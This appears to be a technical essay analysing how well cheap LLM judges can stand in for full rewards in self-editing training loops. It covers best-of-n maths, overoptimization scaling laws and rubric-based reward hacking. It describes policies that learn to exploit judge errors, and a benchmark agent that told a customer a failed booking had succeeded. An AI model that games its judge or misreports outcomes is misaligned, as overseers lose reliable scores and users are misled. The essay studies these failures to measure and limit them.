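This comparison favors the recipe because selecting solvable puzzles nearly guaranteed a perfect score. Finding the recipe also required training and testing models, although applying it afterward takes negligible compute per puzzle.

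The result still shows when a judge might be unnecessary. Each ARC self-edit consists of four yes-or-no choices about data, a choice between two ways of computing the loss, a learning rate, and a number of training passes. The first five choices give 32 combinations. If the same combination works for nearly every puzzle, it makes sense to search for it once with the full reward and then reuse it. For passages, only the prompt and the training settings can be reused, because a list of facts about the Halden Bridge is no use for a passage about photosynthesis.

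### What a test of a judge should include

None of the comparisons above tests a judge that reads individual self-edits. SEAL's procedure already produces most of the data needed to test one. Each round yields 250 self-edits with measured rewards, so two rounds with each of five prompts yield 2,500. Cheong and colleagues measured 750 per round, or 12,000 over four rounds in four set-ups. If the researchers kept the texts and scores, a judge that takes one second per self-edit could score all 14,500 in about four hours, without training the model any further.

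The simplest analysis would measure how often the self-edit that the judge ranks highest for a passage also has the highest full reward. With five self-edits per passage, a judge that picked at random would agree 20% of the time. However, some self-edits get the highest full reward by luck, and this analysis would count a judge as wrong for correctly preferring a better one. A fairer analysis would train again on both the judge's pick and the self-edit with the highest full reward, using new random seeds, and test the resulting models on questions that weren't used to choose either self-edit.

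The choice of self-edits also matters. In set-ups where the model wrote its own templates, Cheong and colleagues generated 60% of the output conservatively and 40% with more randomness, to encourage variety. A judge should easily rank a list of facts above a string of metaphors. High agreement on such a mixture would be weak evidence that the judge can choose among five plain lists of facts, which is a harder task and the one it would face in SEAL.

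Agreement on existing self-edits is only a first step, because the score is meant to train a better proposer. A full experiment would train one proposer on the judge's choices, one on the full reward's choices, and one on self-edits picked at random. SEAL's published baselines don't include the random version, which could matter because Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, with no special training in following instructions. Fine-tuning it on 50 tidy lists might improve its lists even if those 50 were picked at random.

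With all three results, we could calculate the share of the full reward's benefit that the judge recovers:

(A_judge − A_random) / (A_full − A_random),

where each A is the final accuracy of a proposer. Suppose that the random version reaches 42%, the judge's version 45% and the full-reward version 47%. The judge then recovers 60% of the benefit of careful selection. Measured from the untrained model's 39.7%, the figure would be 73%, because the judge would get credit for an improvement that random choice also produces.

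SEAL's 974-question test is too small to measure this well. If two models differ on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the 2-point gap in the example. Reducing the error to 1 point would take about 3,000 questions, or roughly 600 passages. The experiment would also need several training runs for each kind of reward, because a proposer's final accuracy depends partly on which self-edits it happened to sample.

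The comparison should also account for the judge's speed. Comparing proposers after the same number of rounds ignores how much sooner the judge finishes. In the six hours that a full-reward round takes, a judge could score 21,600 self-edits at one second each, not counting the time to write them. That would cover 4,320 passages with five self-edits each, whereas the full-reward round covers 50. The judge also doesn't need questions or reference answers, so the additional passages could come from any text. A judge that makes worse choices on each passage might still train a better proposer if the proposer can learn from 86 times as many passages.

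Finally, the judge should beat simple baselines such as a character count. If it mostly prefers longer lists, its scores will look informative when the candidates vary widely in length, but the character count would work just as well. Comparing lists of similar length would show whether the judge adds anything beyond length.

The measured scores could also help build a better judge. Pari told VentureBeat that later variants of SEAL might learn reward functions as well as training data. One way would be to train a model on past self-edits and their full rewards to predict a new self-edit's reward from its text. Its predictions would need checking as the proposer changed.

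The table below compares the proxy methods with measured accuracy. In all of these experiments the outer loop trained on the full reward, so they don't show how well any of the proxy methods would track accuracy if a proposer were trained to score well on it.

| Cheap method | Cost | Agreement with measured accuracy | Rounds of full-reward training in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longest list | Almost none | Right on two of three pairs of prompts before training; right on all three after it, one by only 0.3 points | 2 |
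| Prefer the format of the test | Almost none | Picks the worst of five prompts before training and the second worst after it | 2 |
| Test each prompt before training | About 1.6 hours per prompt | Correlation of 0.86 across SEAL's five prompts | 2 |
| Test each set-up before training | 150 to 750 inner loops per set-up | Correct order for three of Cheong and colleagues' four set-ups; the fourth rose from last to second | 4 |
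| Reuse a known configuration (ARC) | Almost none once found | Solves all eight puzzles, which the researchers chose to be solvable; 72.5% of the trained model's self-edits succeed | 1 |

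## How judge error turns into worse selections

Until someone runs such an experiment, a short calculation can indicate how accurate a judge would have to be. It covers a single best-of-n choice among self-edits for one passage. (Training repeatedly on such choices raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

### The gain from one choice

Suppose that the true values of the self-edits a model might write for a passage follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The judge's scores are normal too, and their correlation with the true values is ρ, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that scores at random. If the two are jointly normal, a self-edit that scores z standard deviations above the average score has an expected true value that is

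ρσz

above the average true value. With ρ = 0.5, a list that scores two standard deviations above average is typically only one standard deviation better than average. The rest of its high score is luck.

The winner is the self-edit with the highest z. Let e(n) be the average size of the largest of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The winner's expected advantage over a self-edit picked at random is then

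ρσe(n).

The values needed here are e(5) ≈ 1.16, e(15) ≈ 1.74 and e(20) ≈ 1.87. A perfect judge would gain σe(n), so ρ is also the share of the available gain that a real judge captures. Landesberg (2026) derives this result in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* and calls this share "recovery".

The full reward follows the same formula, because it is also an imperfect measurement. Its correlation with true value is its reliability.

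### Five tests or twenty readings

Suppose a full test has a reliability of 0.8 and a judge has ρ = 0.5. These figures are illustrative, not measurements from SEAL. Fully testing five self-edits and keeping the highest scorer gains 0.8 × 1.16σ ≈ 0.93σ. Choosing with the judge gains only 0.58σ from the same five, but 0.93σ from 20.

At SEAL's average speed, fully testing five self-edits takes about two and a half minutes with one training run each, or about seven minutes with three. A judge that needs one second per self-edit can score 20 in 20 seconds, but the proposer must write 20 self-edits instead of five. If the proposer and judge are the same size, writing a self-edit takes about as much computation as reading one, so writing and judging 20 self-edits is equivalent to about 40 readings. If an inner loop is equivalent to 20 to 30 readings, as estimated earlier, writing and fully testing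 five self-edits is equivalent to 105 to 155 readings with one training run each, or 305 to 455 with three.

This advantage depends heavily on ρ.

| Judge's ρ | Self-edits needed to gain 0.93σ | Cost in readings, including writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.4 | about 60 | about 120 |
| 0.3 | about 600 | about 1,200 |
| 0.2 | several hundred thousand | not practical |

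At ρ = 0.4 the judge uses about as much compute as five single-run tests, and at 0.3 it uses more than the three-run tests. The number of candidates required rises quickly as ρ falls because e(n) grows very slowly. Going from 5 candidates to 20 raises e(n) by 0.70, while going from 100 to 400 raises it by only 0.46.

For the same reason, a judge compares best with a small number of full tests. Two full tests gain 0.45σ, which the judge with ρ = 0.5 can beat with four candidates. Fifteen full tests, the number SEAL ran for each ARC puzzle, gain 1.39σ. To match that, the judge would need about 220 candidates, which require 440 readings, roughly equivalent to 15 single-run tests. If the system can produce only five candidates, the judge's gain is limited to 0.58σ, however fast it is.

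The calculation may overrate the full reward, though. The results from Cheong and colleagues imply that scores for self-edits on the same passage have a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a reliability of 0.8, real differences would account for 12 points of that and luck for 9 (12² + 9² = 15²). But if two equally good self-edits lead to different results on one question in five, luck accounts for about 14 points, which leaves only about 5 for real differences and lowers the reliability to about a third. Five full tests would then gain 0.39σ, which the judge could match with three candidates.

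An unreliable test also makes judges look worse than they are. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the test's, the correlation between their scores is the product of their correlations with true value. A judge with ρ = 0.5 would have a correlation of 0.4 with a test whose reliability is 0.8, and 0.17 with one whose reliability is a third. Anyone comparing a judge with the full reward should therefore divide the measured correlation by the test's reliability before using the formula.

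Finally, the gain from selection depends on how many of the candidates are distinct. If 20 lists contain only ten distinct ones, selection by the judge gains about 0.77σ instead of 0.93σ. Duplicates could limit the gain in practice, since the proposals in Cheong and colleagues' experiments quickly became alike.

### Agreement within one passage

The ρ in the formula is a correlation among self-edits for the same passage. A single correlation over all the passages together is easier to compute, but it can be much too high. In the example below, the judge scores two lists for the Halden Bridge passage and two for a harder passage about photosynthesis. For simplicity, we assume that the test results equal the true values.

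| Passage | Self-edit | Judge's score | Questions answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden Bridge | List A | 8 | 40% |
| Halden Bridge | List B | 5 | 80% |
| Photosynthesis | List C | 3 | 0% |
| Photosynthesis | List D | 2 | 20% |

The correlation over all four lists is 0.48 because the judge gives higher scores to lists about the easier passage. Within each passage, however, it gives the worse list the higher score. Choosing the higher-scored list for each passage gives an average of 20%, while choosing at random would give 35%.

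Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, but the correlation was 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the available gain and picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

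Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These shares imply that the judge's ability to tell responses apart contributed only

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.06

to the overall correlation of 0.47. In fact, if we replaced each of the judge's scores with its average score for that prompt, the overall correlation would be about 0.48. Such a judge would be useless for choosing a response.

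The within-prompt correlation predicts selection much better. Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 prompts. Their within-prompt correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, and the judges captured between 19% and 69% of the available gain. For each judge, the share captured was within 6 percentage points of the correlation, so the normal model works quite well here. By the earlier calculation, the best of these judges would need 7 candidates to match five full tests, while a judge with a correlation of 0.27 would need about 2,000. These correlations are for chat responses, and it may be harder to judge how well a model learns from a text than how well the text answers a question.

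The formula predicts 27% for GPT-5 in the main experiment, but GPT-5 achieved 21%. Ties explain some of the gap. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two-thirds of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied. A judge that marks lists out of ten would probably have the same problem. Rescaling the scores while preserving their order can't fix this, because each pair would keep the same winner or remain tied.

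Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the gain captured from 21% to 61%. But when Landesberg had a judge compare every pair among four responses, the results were worse than with separate scores, at 12% versus 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 69% versus 80% for GPT-5. Those tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, so it is safest for a developer to test both formats on the actual task.

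The choice of candidates can also inflate a judge's results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the good responses. Mixing lists of facts with strings of metaphors would inflate the results of a judge of self-edits in the same way.

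In SEAL, by contrast, all five candidates come from one model and are likely to be similar. Landesberg's experiment closest to this setup used four responses from a single model to each of 24 prompts, with a stronger model's scores as the reference. The judge's correlation with the reference was 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts, yet selecting responses with it captured only 2% of the available gain. With so few prompts this could be chance, but it is a reason to test judges on samples from the proposer whose outputs they will score.

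Overall agreement is still useful for some decisions. A developer choosing the best of SEAL's five prompts will average scores over many passages, so errors on individual lists partly cancel. Errors don't cancel this way when the outer loop picks one list for one passage.

### When accepting a failure costs more

Best-of-n selection always keeps a self-edit, so every mistake both accepts a worse one and rejects a better one. A pass-or-fail filter, like SEAL's basic reward, can make either error alone, accepting a failure (a false pass) or rejecting a success (a false fail). Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that false passes do more harm, because they certify something broken, while a false fail only leads to another attempt.

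The agents in the study were language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The main benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The full reward is based on whether the database is in the right state at the end. The judge reads only a record of the conversation and the tool calls. The same frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B, acted as both agent and judge.

Quinn and colleagues started with a generic rubric and used 85 labelled runs to improve it. The judge scored some of these runs, and the model then read the ones the judge had scored wrongly, along with their true outcomes, and revised the rubric. They chose among the revised rubrics using 26 other runs and tested the best one on a final 62 (10 successes and 52 failures).

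| Rubric | Successes passed | False passes | False fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2 | 9 | 8 | 72.6% |
| Revised | 2 | 6 | 8 | 77.4% |

The revised rubric cut false passes from 9 to 6, a drop of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as passing failures about half as often. The two rubrics disagreed on only three runs, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.25). On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47 failures.

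The three runs are examples of over-crediting. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. Under the generic rubric, this run passed with a high score. The revised rubric has a criterion for evidence that the agent fulfilled the request, and removing that criterion raised false passes from 6 to 7. List A could mislead a judge of self-edits in a similar way.

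For a training loop, the most important figure is the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded. This was 2 out of 11 (18%) with the generic rubric and 2 out of 8 (25%) with the revised one, while accepting runs at random would give 16%. So under either rubric, a model trained on the runs that passed would learn mostly from failures. The generic rubric's overall pass rate did not reveal this problem, because it passed 11 runs when 10 had succeeded. The judge also gave numerical scores, but a success was about as likely to score below a failure as above it.

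False passes matter so much here partly because failures outnumber successes by five to one. If both error rates rise by one percentage point, the judge lets in about five more bad runs for every additional good run it rejects. The same would hold for self-edits if useful ones were rare.

But a low false-pass rate isn't enough. A judge that rejected all 62 runs would have no false passes and 84% accuracy, better than either rubric, but would leave nothing to train on. Both real judges rejected 8 of the 10 successes, so a system using either would have to produce about five successful runs for each one it kept.

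Quinn and colleagues also didn't train a model on the accepted runs, so they argue for the difference in harm without measuring it. The difference could sometimes go the other way. In the weight-editing search by Ling and colleagues, a few good edits may have produced most of the improvement, and rejecting one of those could do far more harm than forcing a retry. The argument is more convincing when good self-edits are easy to replace and the system keeps every change it accepts.

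### A tournament in place of training

Training a model on a judge's choices takes a lot of computation, even outside work on self-edits. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three judges with a substitute that used less computation, because a separate training run for each judge would have taken too much.

The three judges learned to compare responses in different ways. The first learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether its final verdict was right. The second learned by self-distillation. A copy of the model read a person's reason for preferring one response, and the judge learned to match the copy's word-by-word predictions without seeing the reason. The third learned the same way, but only from the 30% of positions where the reason narrowed the copy's predictions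 least or widened them. Hong and colleagues designed this last method to keep the judge from relying too heavily on a few criteria. The choice of criteria also matters for self-edits, as in the example of the two lists about the bridge.

For each creative-writing prompt, another model, GLM-4.5-Air, wrote eight responses. Each judge compared them in pairs, and the winners advanced until one was left, which took seven comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared each judge's winner with a fixed reference response. The three judges' winners beat the reference 55.6%, 61.2% and 63.2% of the time, in the order above.

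A knockout tournament among eight responses is much closer to a judge's real task than a test of overall agreement, because every comparison is between responses to the same prompt from the same model. It also shows how errors accumulate. If a judge picks the better response 80% of the time, the best of the eight wins all three matches with a probability of only 0.8³, or about 51%.

The results support the self-distilled judges over the one trained on verdicts alone, at least when Claude Sonnet 5 is the grader. The 2-point difference between the two self-distilled judges is less convincing, because with a few hundred prompts the standard error of each win rate would be about 3 points. The comparison also omits the win rate of a response picked at random, so we can't tell what share of the available gain any judge achieved.

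Hong and colleagues also had no independent measure of quality. Claude Sonnet 5 is itself a judge, and if it shares a preference with the judge under test, such as one for ornate prose, the tournament will count that preference as accuracy. For self-edits, the equivalent of the final comparison would be to train on each winning list and test the changed model, which would require one full test per tournament instead of eight.

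A tournament also does not train the model that writes the responses, so it can show which responses a training run would reinforce at the start, but not what the model would write after learning from them.

### Errors that a correlation hides

In the normal model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, and more candidates always help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this for a score that equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise. In their experiments, a large reward model supplied the "true" scores and smaller ones served as proxies. But as they selected harder, the true score first rose and later fell, so some of the errors must have broken the normal model's assumptions.

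One possibility is heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Extreme errors are then much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies selection by a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V of everything scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average of V as the threshold rises, so the gain from selection shrinks to nothing. If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average V above the threshold grows without limit.

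When the tails are light, a very high total most likely comes from a value and an error that are both fairly high. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total more likely comes from one enormous error, which gives no information about the value.

A small change to the earlier example has a similar effect. Suppose that the judge has ρ = 0.5 but gives one self-edit in a hundred a perfect score, regardless of quality, perhaps because of some odd phrase. No other self-edit gets a perfect score, so one of these flukes wins whenever any are present, and its expected value is only average. The expected gain becomes

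0.99ⁿ × ρσe(n).

The gain is 0.55σ for 5 candidates, 0.76σ for 20, 0.46σ for 100 and almost nothing for 600. No value of n reaches the 0.93σ gain from the five full tests. A score with a maximum can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but rare and very large errors do the same damage within its range. Researchers who checked this judge on 250 self-edits would find two or three flukes and could easily dismiss them.

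Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, models trained to score responses. The scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. For random strings of words and symbols, it was unclear whether one model's scores had heavy tails. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found only modest increases in score. This is fairly reassuring for those two models, but a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error. A general-purpose model prompted with a rubric might also behave differently.

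Light tails also aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the score is noisy for ordinary items, those within one standard deviation of the average, but exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary items with large positive errors. They state that the expected true value of the selected items falls to the average under extreme selection. By my reckoning from the normal tails, it should approach one standard deviation above the average, but either way it stops growing.

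The most troublesome errors are those that a proposer can learn to exploit. Suppose two judges both have ρ = 0.5, but one makes random errors and the other consistently overrates essay-like lists. Using either judge to make a single choice gives the same gain. Over 50 passages, the random errors mostly cancel, so the first judge's winning lists share little except their real strengths. The second judge's winners also share the essay-like style it overrates, and a proposer trained on them will write more lists like list A.

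## What repeated training against a fixed judge does

A judge's scores correlate with true value on a particular set of self-edits, usually those the proposer writes before training. Training on the judge's choices changes what the proposer writes, so the judge soon scores self-edits unlike those a developer checked it on. Training favours whatever raises the score, including anything the judge overrates by mistake.

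Suppose a judge gives credit for both facts and comments on them. Among the untrained model's lists about the Halden Bridge, the longer ones contain more of both, so a high score usually means more facts. But the passage has only about four facts. After a few rounds, most lists state all of them, and only more comments can raise the score. The proposer keeps adding comments, the facts become a small part of the training text, and the changed model learns them less well. The judge's standard stays the same, but the correlation between its scores and true value has gone from positive to negative.

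### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this effect. In place of costly human ratings, they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the "gold" model, as the true scores. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher, in most cases using 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

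They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far a model has moved from where it started. Take many outputs from the optimised model, and for each one work out how many times more probable it has become. The average logarithm of these ratios is the KL divergence, in units called nats if the logarithm is natural. If training confined a model to a tenth of its former outputs (by probability) and left their relative frequencies alone, each would become ten times as probable, and the divergence would be log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. For best-of-n selection it is

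log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R, measured from the unoptimised model's average:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss, and their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it also predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

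The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2, with R in standard deviations of the gold score. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 candidates. The gain there is 1.25, and it falls to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a more robust judge, with a lower β, can make a large difference. Lowering β enough to raise α/β from 2 to 3 moves the peak 2.7 times as far out and makes it about 80% higher. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β, while a single α fitted every size. Gao and colleagues attribute the falling gold score mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, rather than to ordinary noise.

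More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave no improvement, while 8,000 different ones gave a substantial one. This is a warning for anyone who wants to train a judge on measured self-edits. Five self-edits per passage make ten pairs, so one SEAL round provides only 500 comparisons, many of them decided by luck. (Newer models may need fewer.)

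A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from a higher score, but both models' scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A larger proposer may therefore not exploit a fixed judge any sooner, which is mildly reassuring. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues caution that a model able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow this pattern.

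KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. A proposer could increase its KL by changing only its punctuation, which would affect neither score, while a small, targeted change could affect both a lot. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

### From two rounds to twenty

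These formulas give a rough idea of the pressure in a loop like SEAL's, with a fixed judge in place of the full reward. Choosing the best of five self-edits amounts to

log 5 − 4/5 ≈ 0.81 nats.

Suppose fine-tuning then makes the proposer write exactly like its own winners. Each new sample is now equivalent to the best of five from the original model, so the best of five new samples is equivalent to the best of 25. After k rounds, the proposer writes like the best of 5ᵏ samples from the original model. The table shows how the true gain would change over the rounds under two illustrative best-of-n curves.

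| Rounds | Equivalent single choice | KL divergence (nats) | True gain with α = 1, β = 0.2 | True gain with α = 0.85, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 5 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Best of 25 | 2.26 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | Best of 3,125 | 7.05 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| 10 | Best of about 10 million | 15.1 | 0.87 | 1.79 |
| 20 | Best of about 95 trillion | 31.2 | −0.65 | 1.63 |

After two rounds, the two judges produce results too similar to tell apart. The gap after the first round is 0.05 standard deviations, which is well under a point of accuracy if self-edits differ by 12 points or less. SEAL's test could not detect a gap that small. After twenty rounds, one judge has produced a much better proposer, while the other has produced one worse than the untrained model.

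The numbers for later rounds are guesses. After twenty rounds, the divergence is far beyond the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues tested. Real fine-tuning on 50 winners would also copy them imperfectly, so it could move the proposer less than the table assumes, or in ways unrelated to the score. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, ten times as many steps would produce a hundred times the divergence, compared with about 14 times in the table.

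If scores fell during training against a judge, that wouldn't prove the judge caused the drop. Cheong and colleagues' rewriting prompt lost almost 10 points over four rounds of training on the full reward. A long run against a judge therefore needs a full-reward run of the same length for comparison.

### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits some methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true score and found that the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Overoptimization therefore still happens without an explicit proxy. Correcting the training objective for length didn't remove it and may have made it worse, so penalizing long self-edits might not be enough to protect a self-improvement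 loop.

Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true values are normal with standard deviation σ, and a judge learns from M comparisons, they prove that the gain within a KL budget of K is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. For one best-of-five choice, K = 0.81 and the budget limits the gain to 1.27σ. A perfect judge gains 1.16σ, so best-of-n selection is already close to the limit. The second term limits what the data can support. Once K exceeds it, moving the proposer further can't raise the limit, and it may do harm.

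Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true score rose in line with √log M. This fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, although for the smallest proxies it couldn't be distinguished from log M. Either way the returns are poor, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from an unchanged model, and tests with human preferences and actual training are left to future work. The rule also doesn't apply directly to a judge that works from a prompt, because such a judge has no M.

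### Training against a rubric

A judge with a rubric is closer to the proxy in a self-editing loop. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own rubric. The judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Training ran for five passes over 12,519 medical or 19,806 science questions.

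They compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three more capable models, which played no part in training, used the same rubrics to grade the policy's (the model in training) answers to 300 test questions. The researchers then calculated the share of criteria with newly earned credit that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

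| | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% (medicine), 75.8% (science) | 92.1% in both |
| Judge's score during training | Rises sharply | Rises |
| Panel's score during training | Rises much less, then levels off | Closely follows the judge's |
| New credits that the whole panel rejects, medicine | From 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
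| New credits that the whole panel rejects, science | From 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench | Peaks at 0.293 at step 200, then loses a quarter of its gain by step 450 | 0.316 at the last checkpoint, still rising |

By the end of training, most of the new credit the weaker judge gave was wrong, even though its agreement rate was 83% and it had wrongly passed only about 10% of all criteria on the untrained model's medical answers. The end-of-training figure covers only new credit, which shows what the policy is learning to do. The problem was not visible in the weaker judge's score, which was still at or near its highest at the end of the run. Wrongly given credit rose in the same way for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

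The policy exploited three kinds of judging error about equally. A judge might pass a criterion with several parts when the answer covered only some of them, give credit for something the answer only implied, or accept a related topic in place of the exact claim. For example, if a rubric asks whether a list states that a flood in 1902 destroyed the middle span and that the town rebuilt it in steel, a judge might pass a list that mentions only the flood, or one that discusses the rebuilding without giving the date. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many of these errors but in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that they aren't peculiar to one model.

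Even if a judge applied the rubric perfectly, training could still make answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't capture. For the run with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

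A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A rubric that rewards self-edits for stating facts could fail in the same way. A proposer trained on it for long enough might add guesses, which the changed model would then learn.

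This also makes the HealthBench results harder to interpret. Its rubrics assign 76% of their weight to including things, so the steady rise under the stronger judge may partly reflect the same bias. But the panel without a rubric is only another set of judges, and it may penalize length more than a patient or doctor would. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's marks for individual criteria against human experts, but they ran each configuration only once. The growing gap between the weaker judge and the panel seems well supported, because it appears in both subjects and at three model sizes. It is less certain whether the stronger judge made the model worse overall.

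Training against a weak judge can still help if a different measure determines when to stop. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) also trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores but chose the best checkpoint using GPT-5.4. At that checkpoint, the same 7-billion-parameter model had gained 9.4 points on HealthBench. Its answers were also much longer than those from a method without a judge. The two papers share several researchers, so this is not an independent replication.

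The medical run used far more judging than SEAL. With 16 answers per question and five passes, it needed about a million calls to the judge, equivalent to 4,000 rounds of 250 self-edits. If a judge of self-edits ran for two rounds without these failures, that would therefore cover only a tiny part of the range in which the failures appeared.

In most training runs, several biases act at once, and researchers can only infer which one the policy has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding known biases to a rubric judge. They can then directly observe the divergence between the biased score and the intended one, and when it begins. They analyse how easily a policy discovers each bias separately from how much the policy can exploit it. A short test could miss a bias that is hard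 to discover but easy to exploit, because such a bias could have no effect for many rounds and then quickly become dominant.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A careful developer might try to write a proxy for which none of this can happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An unhackable proxy may miss a difference between two policies, but it never reverses their order.

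One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot has a fixed list of rooms to clean. Although this proxy ignores the kitchen, a choice that scores higher on it is never worse overall.

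That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5, while their true values are 1 and 1.5. A language model also chooses its outputs at random, and training adjusts the probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy's probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. If the proxy's surfaces are tilted even slightly from the true reward's, some small change to the policy raises the proxy reward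 and lowers the true reward. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because small variations on them are still available.

A non-trivial unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies, provided that their patterns of behaviour do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition to correct the original theorem. The theorem can apply to a developer's choice among five saved proposers, but not to training, which moves through a continuous set of policies. Even for a finite set, it shows only that a suitable proxy exists, and a particular judge may not be one.

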